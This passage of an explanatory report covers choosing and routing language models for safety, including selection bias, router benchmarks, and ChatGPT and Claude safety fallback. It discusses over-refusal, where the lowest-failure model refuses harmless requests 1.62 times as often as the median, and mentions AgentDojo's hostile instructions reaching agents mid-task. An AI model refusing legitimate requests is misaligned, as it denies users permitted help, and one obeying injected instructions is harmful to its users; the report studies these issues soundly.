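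Halder and colleagues chose the weights themselves and ran each test only once. They had no cost data for four models, including both Qwen models, so only the other models' engineering scores include cost. The top three engineering scores are within 0.6 points of one another, so another run could easily change their order. The difference between Gemini's first and tenth places is better supported because it reflects how often the models reported vulnerabilities at all.

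People can disagree about safety scores in the same way. A compliance officer may want as few harmful answers as possible, while a customer service manager may worry more about refusing legitimate customers. If they agree on the weights before they see the scores, neither can adjust the weights afterwards to favour a particular model.

### Why the best score is usually too good

The model with the lowest measured failure rate is often less safe than its score suggests. Suppose ten models all truly fail on 10% of fraud requests, and a tester gives each one 50 prompts. By chance, some will fail on less than 10% of the prompts and some on more. On average, the best of the ten will fail on about two of its 50 prompts, or 4.0%, but after deployment it will fail on 10% of similar requests.

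*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this disappointment is a general result of picking the option with the best estimate. Even if each estimate is correct on average, the winner's estimate tends to be too favorable, because an option is more likely to win when luck has improved its score.

The size of the error depends on the number of models and the noise in each score. For models that are equally safe, a rough formula is

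expected lowest score = true failure rate − c × standard error

where c is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten and 2.2 for 44. With 50 prompts, the standard error is 4.2 points, so the formula gives 3.5% for ten models. The exact figure is slightly higher because failure rates cannot fall below zero. The best of two such models would appear to fail on 7.6% of prompts, and the best of 44 on only 2.0%. With ten models and 400 prompts each, the best would appear to fail on a little under 8%.

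Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking the estimates, as described earlier, before choosing a model. A simpler remedy is to test the chosen model again on new prompts. Those prompts did not influence the choice, so the choice does not bias the new failure rate.

Choosing the best-performing model below a safety limit, as Liu suggests, can also select a model that passed the safety test by chance. If the limit is a 5% failure rate, a model passes a test of 50 prompts with two failures or fewer. A model whose true failure rate is 10%, twice the limit, passes 11% of the time. Among ten such models, there is a 69% chance that at least one passes. With 400 prompts, each would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

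A model with an inflated score may still be as safe as the alternatives. In the example with ten equally safe models, any choice would have been just as good. Noise leads to a worse choice only if the models differ in safety, and a test is unlikely to miss large differences. Suppose B's true failure rate on fraud is 5 percentage points higher than A's. With 50 prompts each, a tester would pick B about 15% of the time. Compared with always choosing A, relying on the test would therefore raise the failure rate by an average of 15% of 5 points, or about 0.8 points.

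A larger true gap between two models increases the loss from choosing the worse one but makes that mistake less likely. The average loss is at most about 0.17 times the standard error of the measured gap, so with a standard error of 5 points it is less than 1 point. This limit applies only if the deployed model receives the same kinds of requests as the test contained.

### What choosing beforehand cost on HELM Safety

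Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much worse the choice becomes when the requests are of a different kind. They used HELM Safety's results for 44 models, most of them now old, on 393 HarmBench prompts. They counted a response as harmful if either of HELM's two judges labelled it harmful.

They divided the prompts into five parts, chose the model with the lowest failure rate on four of them, and calculated its selection cost relative to the model that did best on the fifth. Each part served as the test once. They repeated this procedure for 200 random pools of each size (two, three and five models) and for the full pool of 44.

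Dividing the prompts at random put a mixture of categories in every part, and the selection cost ranged from 0.3 points for pools of two models to 3.0 points for the full pool. Keeping each category together, so that the test contained only categories absent from the data used to choose the model, raised the cost to between 4.5 and 11.3 points. Another run with held-out categories gave the following results.

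| Models in the pool | Failure rate of the model chosen beforehand | Failure rate of the model chosen in hindsight | Selection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0% | 18.7% | 4.3 points |
| 3 | 19.5% | 12.8% | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 16.2% | 6.5% | 9.7 points |
| 44 | 11.3% | 0.0% | 11.3 points |

The selection cost grows with the size of the pool, but that is no reason to consider fewer models, because the model chosen from all 44 failed about half as often as the one chosen from two. The cost grew because the failure rate of the best model in hindsight fell even faster. With 44 models to choose from, at least one always had no failures on the test part.

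A model picked at random from the 44 would have failed on about 34% of the prompts, while the model chosen beforehand by its scores on other categories failed on 11.3%. A model's scores on some kinds of harm were therefore useful for predicting its safety on others, at least in a pool where the models differed widely in overall safety.

Part of the selection cost arises because it is measured against choosing a different model in hindsight for each test part, which a buyer who needs one model for everything cannot do. Bhatti and Vaddina also calculated the cost against a single model chosen in hindsight on all the prompts. It was then 0.1 to 1.8 points with random parts and 2.2 to 8.4 points with held-out categories. This roughly halved the cost for two models, but it was still much higher with held-out categories than with random parts.

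Luck also widens the gap between the model chosen beforehand and the one that did best in hindsight, because the hindsight winner is selected partly for lucky results (the optimizer's curse). In the example with ten equally safe models, the one chosen beforehand would fail on 10% of new prompts and the hindsight winner on about 4%, a gap of about 6 points due to luck alone. But luck affects the random parts too, where the gap with two models was only 0.3 points, so it is unlikely to explain most of the 4.5-point gap for held-out categories.

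Bhatti and Vaddina's result supports including self-harm prompts in the test. If the charity chose a model using only results for fraud and cybercrime, it would be choosing without results from the category that matters to it, as in the held-out experiment. The result doesn't show that the charity should choose a model by its self-harm score, because in both versions of the experiment they chose the model by its average over all the available prompts.

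The pattern was similar on AgentDojo, where the groups are working environments. For pools of two to five models, the selection cost was 0.3 to 0.4 points when random parts were held out and 2.7 to 2.8 points when whole environments were held out. AgentDojo's data cover only three environments, too few to estimate the selection cost in others. On LLMRouterBench, which measures ability rather than safety, the full pool of 20 models had no selection cost even when whole datasets were held out.

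### How far the result extends

Unfamiliar categories added a large selection cost on only one of the seven safety datasets that Bhatti and Vaddina examined. They had decided in advance to count a dataset as support if the 95% interval for the extra cost of held-out groups lay entirely above zero, and three datasets met this criterion. The table gives the selection cost for pools of two models.

| Dataset | Models | Groups held out | Cost, held-out groups | Cost, random parts | Criterion met |
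|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench prompts in HELM Safety | 44 | 7 categories | 4.5 points | 0.3 points | yes |
| SORRY-Bench | 43 | 4 groups of categories | 0.8 points | 0.4 points | yes |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 87 | 16 categories | 0.5 points | 0.02 points | yes |
| HarmBench's own attack results | 19 | 16 attacks | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | no |
| XSTest's unsafe prompts in HELM Safety | 44 | 8 categories | 0.4 points | 0.2 points | no |
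| SimpleSafetyTests in HELM Safety | 44 | 5 categories | 0.6 points | 0.7 points | no |
| XSTest, labelled by people | 5 | 8 categories | 0.03 points | 0.05 points | no |

HarmBench's own results passed a different statistical test that Bhatti and Vaddina added later. In the other three datasets that missed the criterion, some models had no failures. A buyer who picks one of those models could not have chosen a better one, so there is little room for a selection cost. The same may be true of some current models on plain requests, since several now have failure rates close to zero.

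On six of the seven datasets, choosing between two models based on the wrong categories led to an average loss of less than 1 point. But an average can hide a large loss in one category. In the HELM data, the loss from choosing between two models ranged from 1.3 points on one test part to 11.8 on another, and the average was 2.4 points without the part that had the largest loss.

Copyright accounts for much of the extra selection cost for held-out categories, which fell from 4.1 points to 1.1 when copyright was removed from the data. When copyright was the only category held out, the selection cost was 11.9 points. Zhang also found that a judge's verdicts depended more on the wording of its instructions for copyright than for any other category. For a bank or a charity that has little interest in copyright, the 1.1-point figure is probably more relevant.

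The cost also depended on how the categories were divided into five parts. Across 200 random divisions, it averaged 3.7 points for two models and mostly fell between 2.6 and 4.5. The headline figure therefore came from a division with one of the higher costs.

The choice of judge had little effect on the direction of the result but a large effect on its size. For pools of two models, the cost with held-out categories was 2.9 points under one judge and 4.3 under the other. With random parts, it was 0.2 points under both. For the full pool of 44, the cost was 11.3 points when a response counted as harmful if either judge labelled it harmful, but 1.2 when the GPT judge decided alone. The result for small pools is therefore much more reliable than the 11.3 points for the full pool.

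### The safest model may refuse too much

A buyer who looks only at failure rates may choose a model that refuses many legitimate requests. In the HELM data, the model with the lowest failure rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, according to Bhatti and Vaddina. HELM Safety measures these refusals using XSTest's risky-sounding prompts, so the ratio is weak evidence of how often the model refuses ordinary requests.

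Foundry's chart of quality against safety might not show over-refusal, because none of the tests that Microsoft lists for its quality score is designed to measure it. Those tests cover subjects such as reasoning, science, coding and general knowledge. A model could therefore score well on both axes and still refuse to answer customers' innocent questions about fraud.

The bank can add over-refusal to its calculation. Suppose it receives 100 harmful requests a week and 1,000 harmless requests that sound risky, such as questions about how card fraud works. Model A would give about four fewer harmful answers a week than B. If B refused 5% of the risky-sounding harmless requests and A refused 1.62 times as many, or 8.1%, A would refuse 31 more of them a week. A would then be the better choice only if preventing one harmful answer mattered at least as much as avoiding eight wrongful refusals.

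The bank would probably accept more refusals of harmless requests to prevent detailed help with stealing from other customers, but it might not accept them to block answers about fraud that a customer could find with a web search. The bank would need to measure how often models refuse both harmful and harmless requests from its own users, because judges disagree more about over-refusal than about harm. HELM's two judges ranked about a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders on XSTest's harmless prompts, more than three times the share on HarmBench.

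## Routing each request to the model expected to handle it best

A buyer can keep several models and let a router choose one for each request, usually before any model starts to answer.

### How a router decides

A learned router first turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its content, usually with a small language model called an encoder. It uses these numbers to predict each model's chance of failing on the request, then sends the request to the model with the lowest predicted chance.

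The router bases its predictions on past results. Every model in the pool answers the same training requests, the responses are graded by a judge or against an answer key, and the router learns which requests each model tends to get wrong. A simple version, the nearest-neighbour router, finds the training requests most similar to the new one and counts how often each model failed on them. If A failed on 3 of the 20 most similar requests and B on 1, the router predicts a 15% chance of failure for A and 5% for B, and picks B.

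*SCX Router* (Stepanov, Smechov and colleagues, 2026) describes a router from two companies, Knowledgator and SCX.ai, that scores how well each available model suits a request. Separate rules then exclude models that break the deployer's requirements, such as those on privacy or safety, and weigh the remaining scores against cost and speed. On 1,000 selected tasks, the router's choices scored 0.707 on average, compared with 0.696 for the best single model used for every task. The companies measured this small gain in ability themselves.

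A category profile can serve as a much simpler router. A classifier identifies the request's category, and a fixed table lists the model with the lowest failure rate in that category. For the invented models, the table would send self-harm requests to B and everything else to A. This router would send every fraud request to A, whereas a learned router could send some to B if past results suggested that B handled them better. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026), from the open-source project vLLM Semantic Router, proposes filling such a table from live traffic, with separate entries for each model, subject, set of tools and type of failure.

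Even a simple routing table depends on its classifier. The figures below compare the invented models on equal numbers of fraud, self-harm and cybercrime requests, and on the bank's mix of 80% fraud, 5% self-harm and 15% cybercrime.

| Overall failure rate | Equal numbers | The bank's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| Always B | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| Fixed table, every request sent to the right model | 5.0% | 4.4% |
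| Fixed table, 10% of each category sent to the wrong model | 5.5% | 4.8% |

A perfect table helps the bank only a little, because only one in 20 harmful requests concerns self-harm. If the classifier misdirects 10% of each category, the bank does slightly worse than if it used A for everything, because the extra failures on misdirected fraud requests outweigh the improvement on self-harm. With equal numbers of each kind of request, routing with the same classifier is still worthwhile.

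### The gap between the best fixed model and the oracle

The usual argument for routing starts from the oracle, the hypothetical router that fails only when every model in the pool fails. The oracle gap is the most that any router could gain over the best fixed model:

oracle gap = failure rate of the best fixed model − failure rate of the oracle

The gap equals the share of requests on which the best fixed model fails and some other model succeeds. For A and B with equal numbers of requests, it is between 2.3 and 7.3 points, depending on how often the two fail on the same prompts.

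A large oracle gap doesn't show that a router could close it. Suppose two models each fail on a random 10% of requests, independently of each other and of the requests' content. Both fail on 1% of requests, so the oracle gap is 9 points. But nothing in a request indicates which model will fail on it, so no router can do better than either model alone.

Adding models makes the oracle look even better, because only one of them has to succeed on each prompt. In the HELM Safety results that Bhatti and Vaddina analysed, the oracle failed on 15.7% of HarmBench prompts for random pools of two models, while the best fixed model, chosen in hindsight on all the prompts, failed on 21.6%, a gap of 5.9 points. For pools of five, the rates were 2.9% and 10.6%, a gap of 7.7 points. For the full pool of 44, the oracle failed on none and the best fixed model on 3.3%, a gap of 3.3 points.

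*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) distinguishes the oracle gap from the largest gain a router could achieve using only the information it has before any model answers. This achievable gain can never exceed the oracle gap, and it is zero in the example with random failures. An actual router may gain less, or even do worse than the best fixed model. The largest achievable gain is usually unknown, so one router's failure doesn't prove that a better router would fail too.

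### How much of the gap routers recover in tests of ability

Most routing studies measure ability, so they report correct answers instead of failures. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four standard benchmarks. They compared a range of routers with the best fixed model for each benchmark.

| Test | Questions | Best fixed model | Oracle | Oracle gap | Strongest router's gain | Share of gap recovered |
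|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 300 | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 300 | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 points | 2.6 points | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 200 | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 points | 1.5 points | 7.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 300 | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 points | 2.3 points | 7.6% |

The strongest router's gains are three to eight questions per test. Shihab and colleagues also calculated intervals that account for picking the best of several models and routers after seeing the results. On all four tests, the interval for the oracle gap was above zero, but the interval for the best router's gain included zero. The results therefore show that the models succeed on different questions, but not that the routers can exploit this.

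Lucky guesses probably inflate some of these gaps. ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU are multiple-choice tests with four options per question. If eight models guessed independently, at least one would be right 90% of the time, which would count as a correct answer for the oracle. Real models often make the same wrong guess, so the effect is smaller in practice. Guessing can't explain much of the 20-point gap on GSM8K, where a model has to produce a number.

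Comparisons with more models and routing methods found a similar pattern. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 sets of questions. One of its pools contained 20 models with about 7 billion parameters each. Shihab and colleagues list the average accuracies for that pool, including those below.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 48.8% |
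| Best fixed model, chosen in hindsight | 68.0% |
| Strongest learned router | 71.9% |
| Fixed table by question set, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| Oracle | 91.6% |

The strongest router recovered about 17% of the oracle gap. A table that assigned one model to each set of questions did slightly better than any learned router, but it was built with hindsight. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the routers' gain comes from distinguishing broad subjects such as mathematics and programming. One learned router scored only 61.3%, well below the best fixed model. In a separate pool of 13 leading models, several routers, including the commercial service OpenRouter, also failed to beat the best fixed model.

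Routing methods with quite different designs perform almost equally well. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on five benchmarks. One of the benchmarks came from *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024), which published more than 405,000 recorded model results for such comparisons. The five strongest methods differed by an average of 0.22 points, and the best result on each benchmark was 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router averaged 76.95% across the benchmarks, compared with 77.01% for the best method.

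Lu and colleagues think the routers mainly learn which models are strong overall. Such a router does poorly when a usually weaker model is one of the few to answer correctly. In their own benchmark of nine models, 14% of the questions were answered correctly by at most three models, but these questions accounted for 65% of the gap between the routers and the oracle.

Lu and colleagues increased the number of training questions from about 23,000 to 302,000, used larger encoders and trained the encoders along with the routers. Together, these changes improved eight routers by an average of only 1.24 points. They also asked each model every question ten times and used the majority result, but about 93% of the gap remained. Randomness in single responses therefore explains little of the gap, although using the majority result doesn't remove lucky guesses that a model makes every time.

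### When a table by task type is enough

If routers mostly recognise the type of task, a fixed table matching each type to a model might work without any learning. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) tested this idea on 14 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The test had 98 questions of seven types, such as coding, arithmetic and using tools, each in Korean, English and Hindi, making 294 in total. Every model answered all 294 twice with identical settings, and the main analysis gave credit for a question only if the model answered it correctly both times.

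| Choice of model | Questions correct in both runs (of 294) |
|---|---|
| Best fixed model (Claude Opus 5) | 245 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 |
| Oracle | 274 |

The oracle gap was 29 questions. Choosing one model for each task type recovered 21 of them, and choosing separately for each language recovered two more. The remaining six required a router that could tell individual questions apart. Shihab and colleagues had compared their routers with the best model for each test, so their baseline already included most of the gain from choosing by task type. The difference in baselines helps explain why their routers recovered so little.

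However, Lee chose the table and scored it on the same 294 questions, so the gain of 21 is probably too high. Each task type has only 42 questions, so the model with the top score out of 14 may owe part of its lead to luck. If all 14 models were equally good at every task type, with an accuracy of 83% and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, choosing the top scorer for each type would still appear to gain about 13 questions over the best fixed model. This is only a rough guide because Lee's models aren't equally good, but a table tested on new questions would probably gain considerably less than 21.

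The second run is a rare check on how stable such results are. Of the 4,116 combinations of model and question, 221 (5.37%) changed between correct and incorrect, even though the settings were the same and the temperature was 0. Most of the changes cancelled out, with 115 going from correct to incorrect and 106 the other way. If about 16 of one model's 294 answers change at random, its score typically moves by about four questions, or 1.4 points. A router that leads by one or two points on a test of this size could lose that lead in another run.

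The baseline, the best single model, was also unstable. Claude Opus 5 led the next model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, by one question. Across ten ways of scoring the results, such as excluding answers that reached the length limit or counting only one language, five different models came first or tied for first. A router's gain over the best model therefore depends partly on how the evaluator scores the answers.

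The evidence that routing saves money is stronger. With a version of the table designed to reduce costs at the expense of a few correct answers, routing got 262 questions right for $3.33 per run. Claude Opus 5 alone got 245 right for $7.69. Using a cheaper model for all coding questions reduced the cost to $0.51 and the score to 259. Lee also chose these tables after seeing the results, but the cost differences are far larger than the 4% change in the total bill between the two runs.

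### Safety routing on familiar and unfamiliar categories

A router that saves money can make a system less safe. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested routers that chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mistral 7B, both now old. The routers were trained on people's preferences between models' answers. One router sent GPT-4o every simple coding question, which Mistral could have answered just as well, but only 4% of harmful requests. Two others sent it 8% and 48% of harmful requests. Mistral complied with all the harmful requests, while GPT-4o refused all those that came without an attack. A system using the first router would therefore have been much less safe than GPT-4o alone. Work cited by Bhatti and Vaddina has shown that routers can also be manipulated.

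Bhatti and Vaddina trained routers to predict harmful responses instead, using the same HELM Safety results from mostly old models. They evaluated the predictions with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a given model, AUROC is the probability that the router predicts a higher risk for a request the model failed on than for one it handled safely. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

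When Bhatti and Vaddina split the prompts at random, so that the router had seen every category in training, the AUROC was 0.86. When they held some categories out of training, it fell to 0.65, because the router could not learn how risky those categories were for each model and had to rely on other similarities between requests. A much larger encoder, with 8 billion parameters, raised the AUROC for held-out categories only to 0.69.

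A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good routing. It measures how well the router separates risky requests from safe ones for a single model, but a router has to compare models on the same request. Bhatti and Vaddina predicted each model's failures from how often the other 43 models had failed on the same request. This measure of difficulty achieved an AUROC of 0.80 without using the request's text. But if a request is difficult for nearly every model, knowing its difficulty doesn't help much in choosing between them.

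On familiar categories, the router still had a lower failure rate than even the best fixed model chosen in hindsight, by 1.5 to 3.6 points depending on the size of the pool. It can do better than any single model because it can send different requests to different models. With pools of two models, its failure rate was 2.4 points lower than that of the fixed model chosen in hindsight and 2.7 points lower than that of the one chosen beforehand. Part of this gain may come from copyright requests, which are easy to recognise and caused most of the extra failures from choosing a suboptimal model in these data.

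The results for held-out categories look encouraging at first. The router's failure rates below come from its published differences from the other two columns.

| Models in the pool | Model chosen beforehand | Router | Best fixed model in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0% | 22.3% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 18.1% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 16.2% | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| 44 | 11.3% | 8.2% | 0.0% |

The router appears to beat the model chosen beforehand at every pool size, by up to 3.1 points, but very little of this advantage comes from routing. Bhatti and Vaddina allowed the router to give its predictions for individual requests more or less weight:

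score = λ × predicted risk on this request + (1 − λ) × average predicted risk over all requests

At λ = 1, the router relies entirely on its prediction for the request. At λ = 0, it always picks the model with the lowest average predicted risk, whatever the request. Bhatti and Vaddina chose λ using only the training data. For pools of three, five and 44 models, the chosen value was 0 in every test, so the router sent every request in a test to the same model. For pools of two, it was 0 in four tests out of five and 0.2 in the other.

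In 82% to 91% of comparisons, the router sent every request in the test to the model that had been chosen beforehand, so the median difference between the two methods was zero. The average gain came from the remaining comparisons, where the router nearly always sent every request to a single different model that happened to do better. With all 44 models, this happened in only two of five tests, so the 3.1-point advantage is weak evidence even for using the router to choose a single model.

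Relying entirely on the predictions (λ = 1) would have been worse. With held-out categories and pools of five models, the router failed on 15.5% of prompts, against 10.6% for the best fixed model chosen in hindsight on all the prompts. It beat that model in at most 4% of the pools tested. Hindsight gave the fixed model an advantage, but the comparison still shows how far the router was from closing the oracle gap.

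The case for safety routing therefore depends on how closely future requests resemble the router's training data. A bank that has tested its models on the kinds of fraud requests it receives might gain a few points from routing, because future requests would be fairly similar to that data. A new kind of scam would resemble it less. To check how well the router handles new scams, the bank could leave one kind of fraud out of the training data and see whether the router still beats the model the bank would otherwise use.

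It could also estimate the possible gain beforehand. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated how much a perfect router would improve on a model chosen beforehand based on the wrong categories or attacks. They also calculated how much of that improvement would come from choosing a better fixed model for each part of the test. The table gives the results for pools of two models.

| Dataset | Perfect router's gain | Share available from a better fixed choice |
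|---|---|---|
| HarmBench prompts in HELM Safety | 8.0 points | 57% |
| HarmBench's own attack results | 6.2 points | 3% |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 4.3 points | 12% |
| SORRY-Bench | 1.9 points | 40% |

On the HELM data, a deployer could get more than half of the possible improvement by testing the right categories and choosing a better single model. On HarmBench's attack results, nearly all of the improvement would require choosing a model for each request. This fits the earlier finding that different attacks work on different models. However, a router would still have to recognise from the request which of the two models the attack would work on. On the remaining three datasets, even a perfect router would gain about 1 point or less.

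### Choosing a model before an agent starts work

Routing is harder for agents because the danger may appear only after the router has chosen a model. In AgentDojo, for example, hostile instructions reach the agent while it is working, so a router that reads only the user's task can't detect them.

Bhatti and Vaddina calculated how much a router could reduce failures if it always picked a model that would complete the whole run safely. This perfect router lowered the failure rate by at most about 1 point compared with the best fixed model chosen in hindsight, and by 1.8 points compared with a model chosen beforehand. The gains were small because one configuration, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost never failed.

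The router that Bhatti and Vaddina trained did not improve on the fixed choice. On one family of attacks, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.88, higher than on HarmBench's familiar categories, but with λ set to 0 it sent every task in a test to the same model. When they removed the safest configurations from the pool, a router beat the fixed choice in most tests, though it completed fewer of the users' tasks. They don't count this as evidence for routing, because they had used the same results to decide which configurations to remove.

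These results show that routing is unnecessary when one model is almost never fooled. They provide little evidence about pools in which each agent resists attacks that defeat the others, where routing should help most. Bhatti and Vaddina have no such pool in their data and describe this as the main gap in their evidence.

A system could also switch models partway through a task, after a suspicious instruction appears. Existing test results can't show how well that would work, because a single model handled each run from start to finish. A model that took over halfway would inherit the first model's actions and might behave differently than it did in its own run. Testing this would require pausing runs at the same point and continuing them with different models.

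### Routing by severity and escalating after an answer

A router that minimises failures treats a bad answer about card fraud and a bad answer about suicide as equally serious. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose that a router should also consider how much damage a failure would do. The name stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, and they define it as

RADE = value of correctly completed requests − λ × (costs of computing, retries and human review + expected cost of failures)

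Here λ converts costs into the same units as value and is unrelated to Bhatti and Vaddina's λ. The expected cost of failures combines frequency and severity much as the bank's calculation did, but Abbas and colleagues include only failures that can reasonably be priced, such as a refund issued by mistake. For harms that can't, such as a severe clinical error, the deployer sets a maximum probability that must not be exceeded, whatever the savings.

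Such a limit can change whether routing is worthwhile. Suppose the bank allows self-harm failures on at most 0.3% of its harmful requests. Always using A would break the limit, because 5% of the requests concern self-harm and A fails on 12% of those, or 0.6% of all harmful requests. Always using B would meet the limit, at 0.25%, and so would the table that misdirects 10% of requests, at just under 0.29%. The table is then the bank's best option, because its total failure rate is 4.8%, against 8.7% for B. Without the limit, A would be slightly better than the table.

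However, it would be hard to verify that the bank meets its limit. A limit of 0.3% of all harmful requests allows failures on 6% of self-harm requests, and B's true failure rate on these is 5%. The bank would need roughly 3,000 self-harm prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that B's rate is below 6%. It would need many more for the router, whose 5.7% rate is even closer to the limit.

Abbas and colleagues also want the system to be able to send a request to a stronger model or a person after a model has answered, for example when a checking program returns an uncertain result or the sources behind the answer conflict. In the plateau study, Lu and colleagues similarly conclude that further progress may require routers to examine part of a model's answer, because the request alone doesn't contain enough information to predict which model will succeed.

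The RADE paper illustrates its framework with five kinds of deployment but doesn't test it in an experiment. Bhatti and Vaddina examined 96 cascades, a related design in which a cheap model handles some requests and a more expensive one handles the rest. Sixteen had lower failure rates than fixed models, or mixtures of them, with the same planned cost, but by less than half a point. Thirteen of the 16 completed users' tasks as well as the alternatives did. In 12 of those 13, the benefit came from the cheap model itself, and escalating requests to the expensive model added nothing. In the other, escalation reduced the failure rate by 5.7 points. A deployer considering a cascade should therefore also test the cheap model on its own.

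## Safety routing and fallback in ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT and Claude have both moved some requests to a different model for safety reasons. An automated check recognises a sensitive topic, and a company rule determines which model answers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a router that predicts which model is least likely to fail.

### ChatGPT's switch for sensitive messages

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models because it trains them to reason about written safety guidelines before answering. In its tests, they followed the guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

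Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that a test had begun (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system could temporarily switch individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for such topics. Users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

The Decoder reported complaints that this was patronising and not transparent enough. It also described one user's analysis, which found that harmless emotional or personal prompts often triggered the switch. That is weak evidence of how often this happened, but checks for something rare usually produce many false alarms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Out of 100,000 messages, a classifier that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 45 correctly and about 1,000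 wrongly.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster default model, on 3 October to respond better to distress. OpenAI said that Instant now did this as well as GPT-5 Thinking, but gave no figures. The router then began sending sensitive messages to Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or let ChatGPT choose.

OpenAI removed GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026, along with GPT-4o, the older model whose users had complained most about the switching. In its model release notes up to August 2026, OpenAI announced neither a replacement model for sensitive messages nor an end to the routing. Since October 2026, ordinary chats have used GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, depending on the user's plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The 2025 description is therefore out of date, at least about which models are involved.

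### Retraining the default model

Instead of routing around a model's weakness, a developer can repair the model, as OpenAI did with the October update. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that the update had reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%. The table shows failure rates from OpenAI's category tests, calculated from the shares of acceptable responses in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

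| Category | August version | October version | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 72.7% | 7.4% | −90% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 49.3% | 2.4% | −95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | −47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | −44% |
| Non-violent illegal activity | 28.0% | 20.0% | −29% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | +12% |

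OpenAI built the first two tests, which were new, around cases that its existing models handled badly. This exaggerates the improvement, because some of those cases reflect weaknesses specific to the older models. OpenAI estimated smaller reductions in real traffic for mental health (65%) and emotional reliance (80%). Its estimate for self-harm was also 65%, which is larger than the reductions in the table.

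Clinicians also compared responses to difficult conversations and found 39% fewer undesired responses for mental health, 52% fewer for self-harm and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. These reductions are relative to GPT-4o, not the August version of GPT-5, so they measure a different change. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so individual verdicts are open to doubt. But the mental health test contained more than 1,000 conversations, so sampling noise cannot explain a fall of 65 percentage points.

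OpenAI used its category results to find and repair a weakness, which is a sounder use of a profile than choosing between two nearly tied models. Retraining also doesn't depend on a classifier detecting a user's distress. However, a charity that buys access to a closed model can't retrain it, and an update can affect other behaviour. The October version gave false answers on a test of factual questions 52% of the time, up from 49%. The small rise for extremism could be due to chance, since even with 1,000 prompts the margin of error would be about 2 points.

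OpenAI has continued to work on the default model. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use when a later conversation raises a serious concern. In tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how often the model still failed.

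### How Claude passes a request to another model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, but has more safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request for dangerous subjects. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger them.

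Some checks have two stages. For cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5, a probe examines the model's internal activity, and a second model then judges the exchanges the probe flags, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains.

The next table shows where flagged requests go. The rows for the Opus models come from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model requested | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building frontier AI models |
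|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | an Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | no fallback | no fallback |

"Dual-use" knowledge, as in virology and toxicology, could be used for medicine or for a weapon. Another classifier stops attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning. Anthropic recommends no fallback for these attempts and blocks them outright on Opus 5 and 5.5.

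In Anthropic's own apps, switching is on by default. When a switch happens, the user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation then stays with the Opus model unless the user switches back. Users can turn switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

Developers who use the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, have to turn on fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens:

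1. A classifier stops the request. The developer receives a normal response with status code 200, which means success, and a stop reason of "refusal". The response usually names a category, such as "cyber" or "bio".
2. If the developer has turned on fallback, the API sends the same request to the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. The developer can instead list up to three permitted models, which the API tries in order.
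3. The response names the model that answered and marks the point where it took over.
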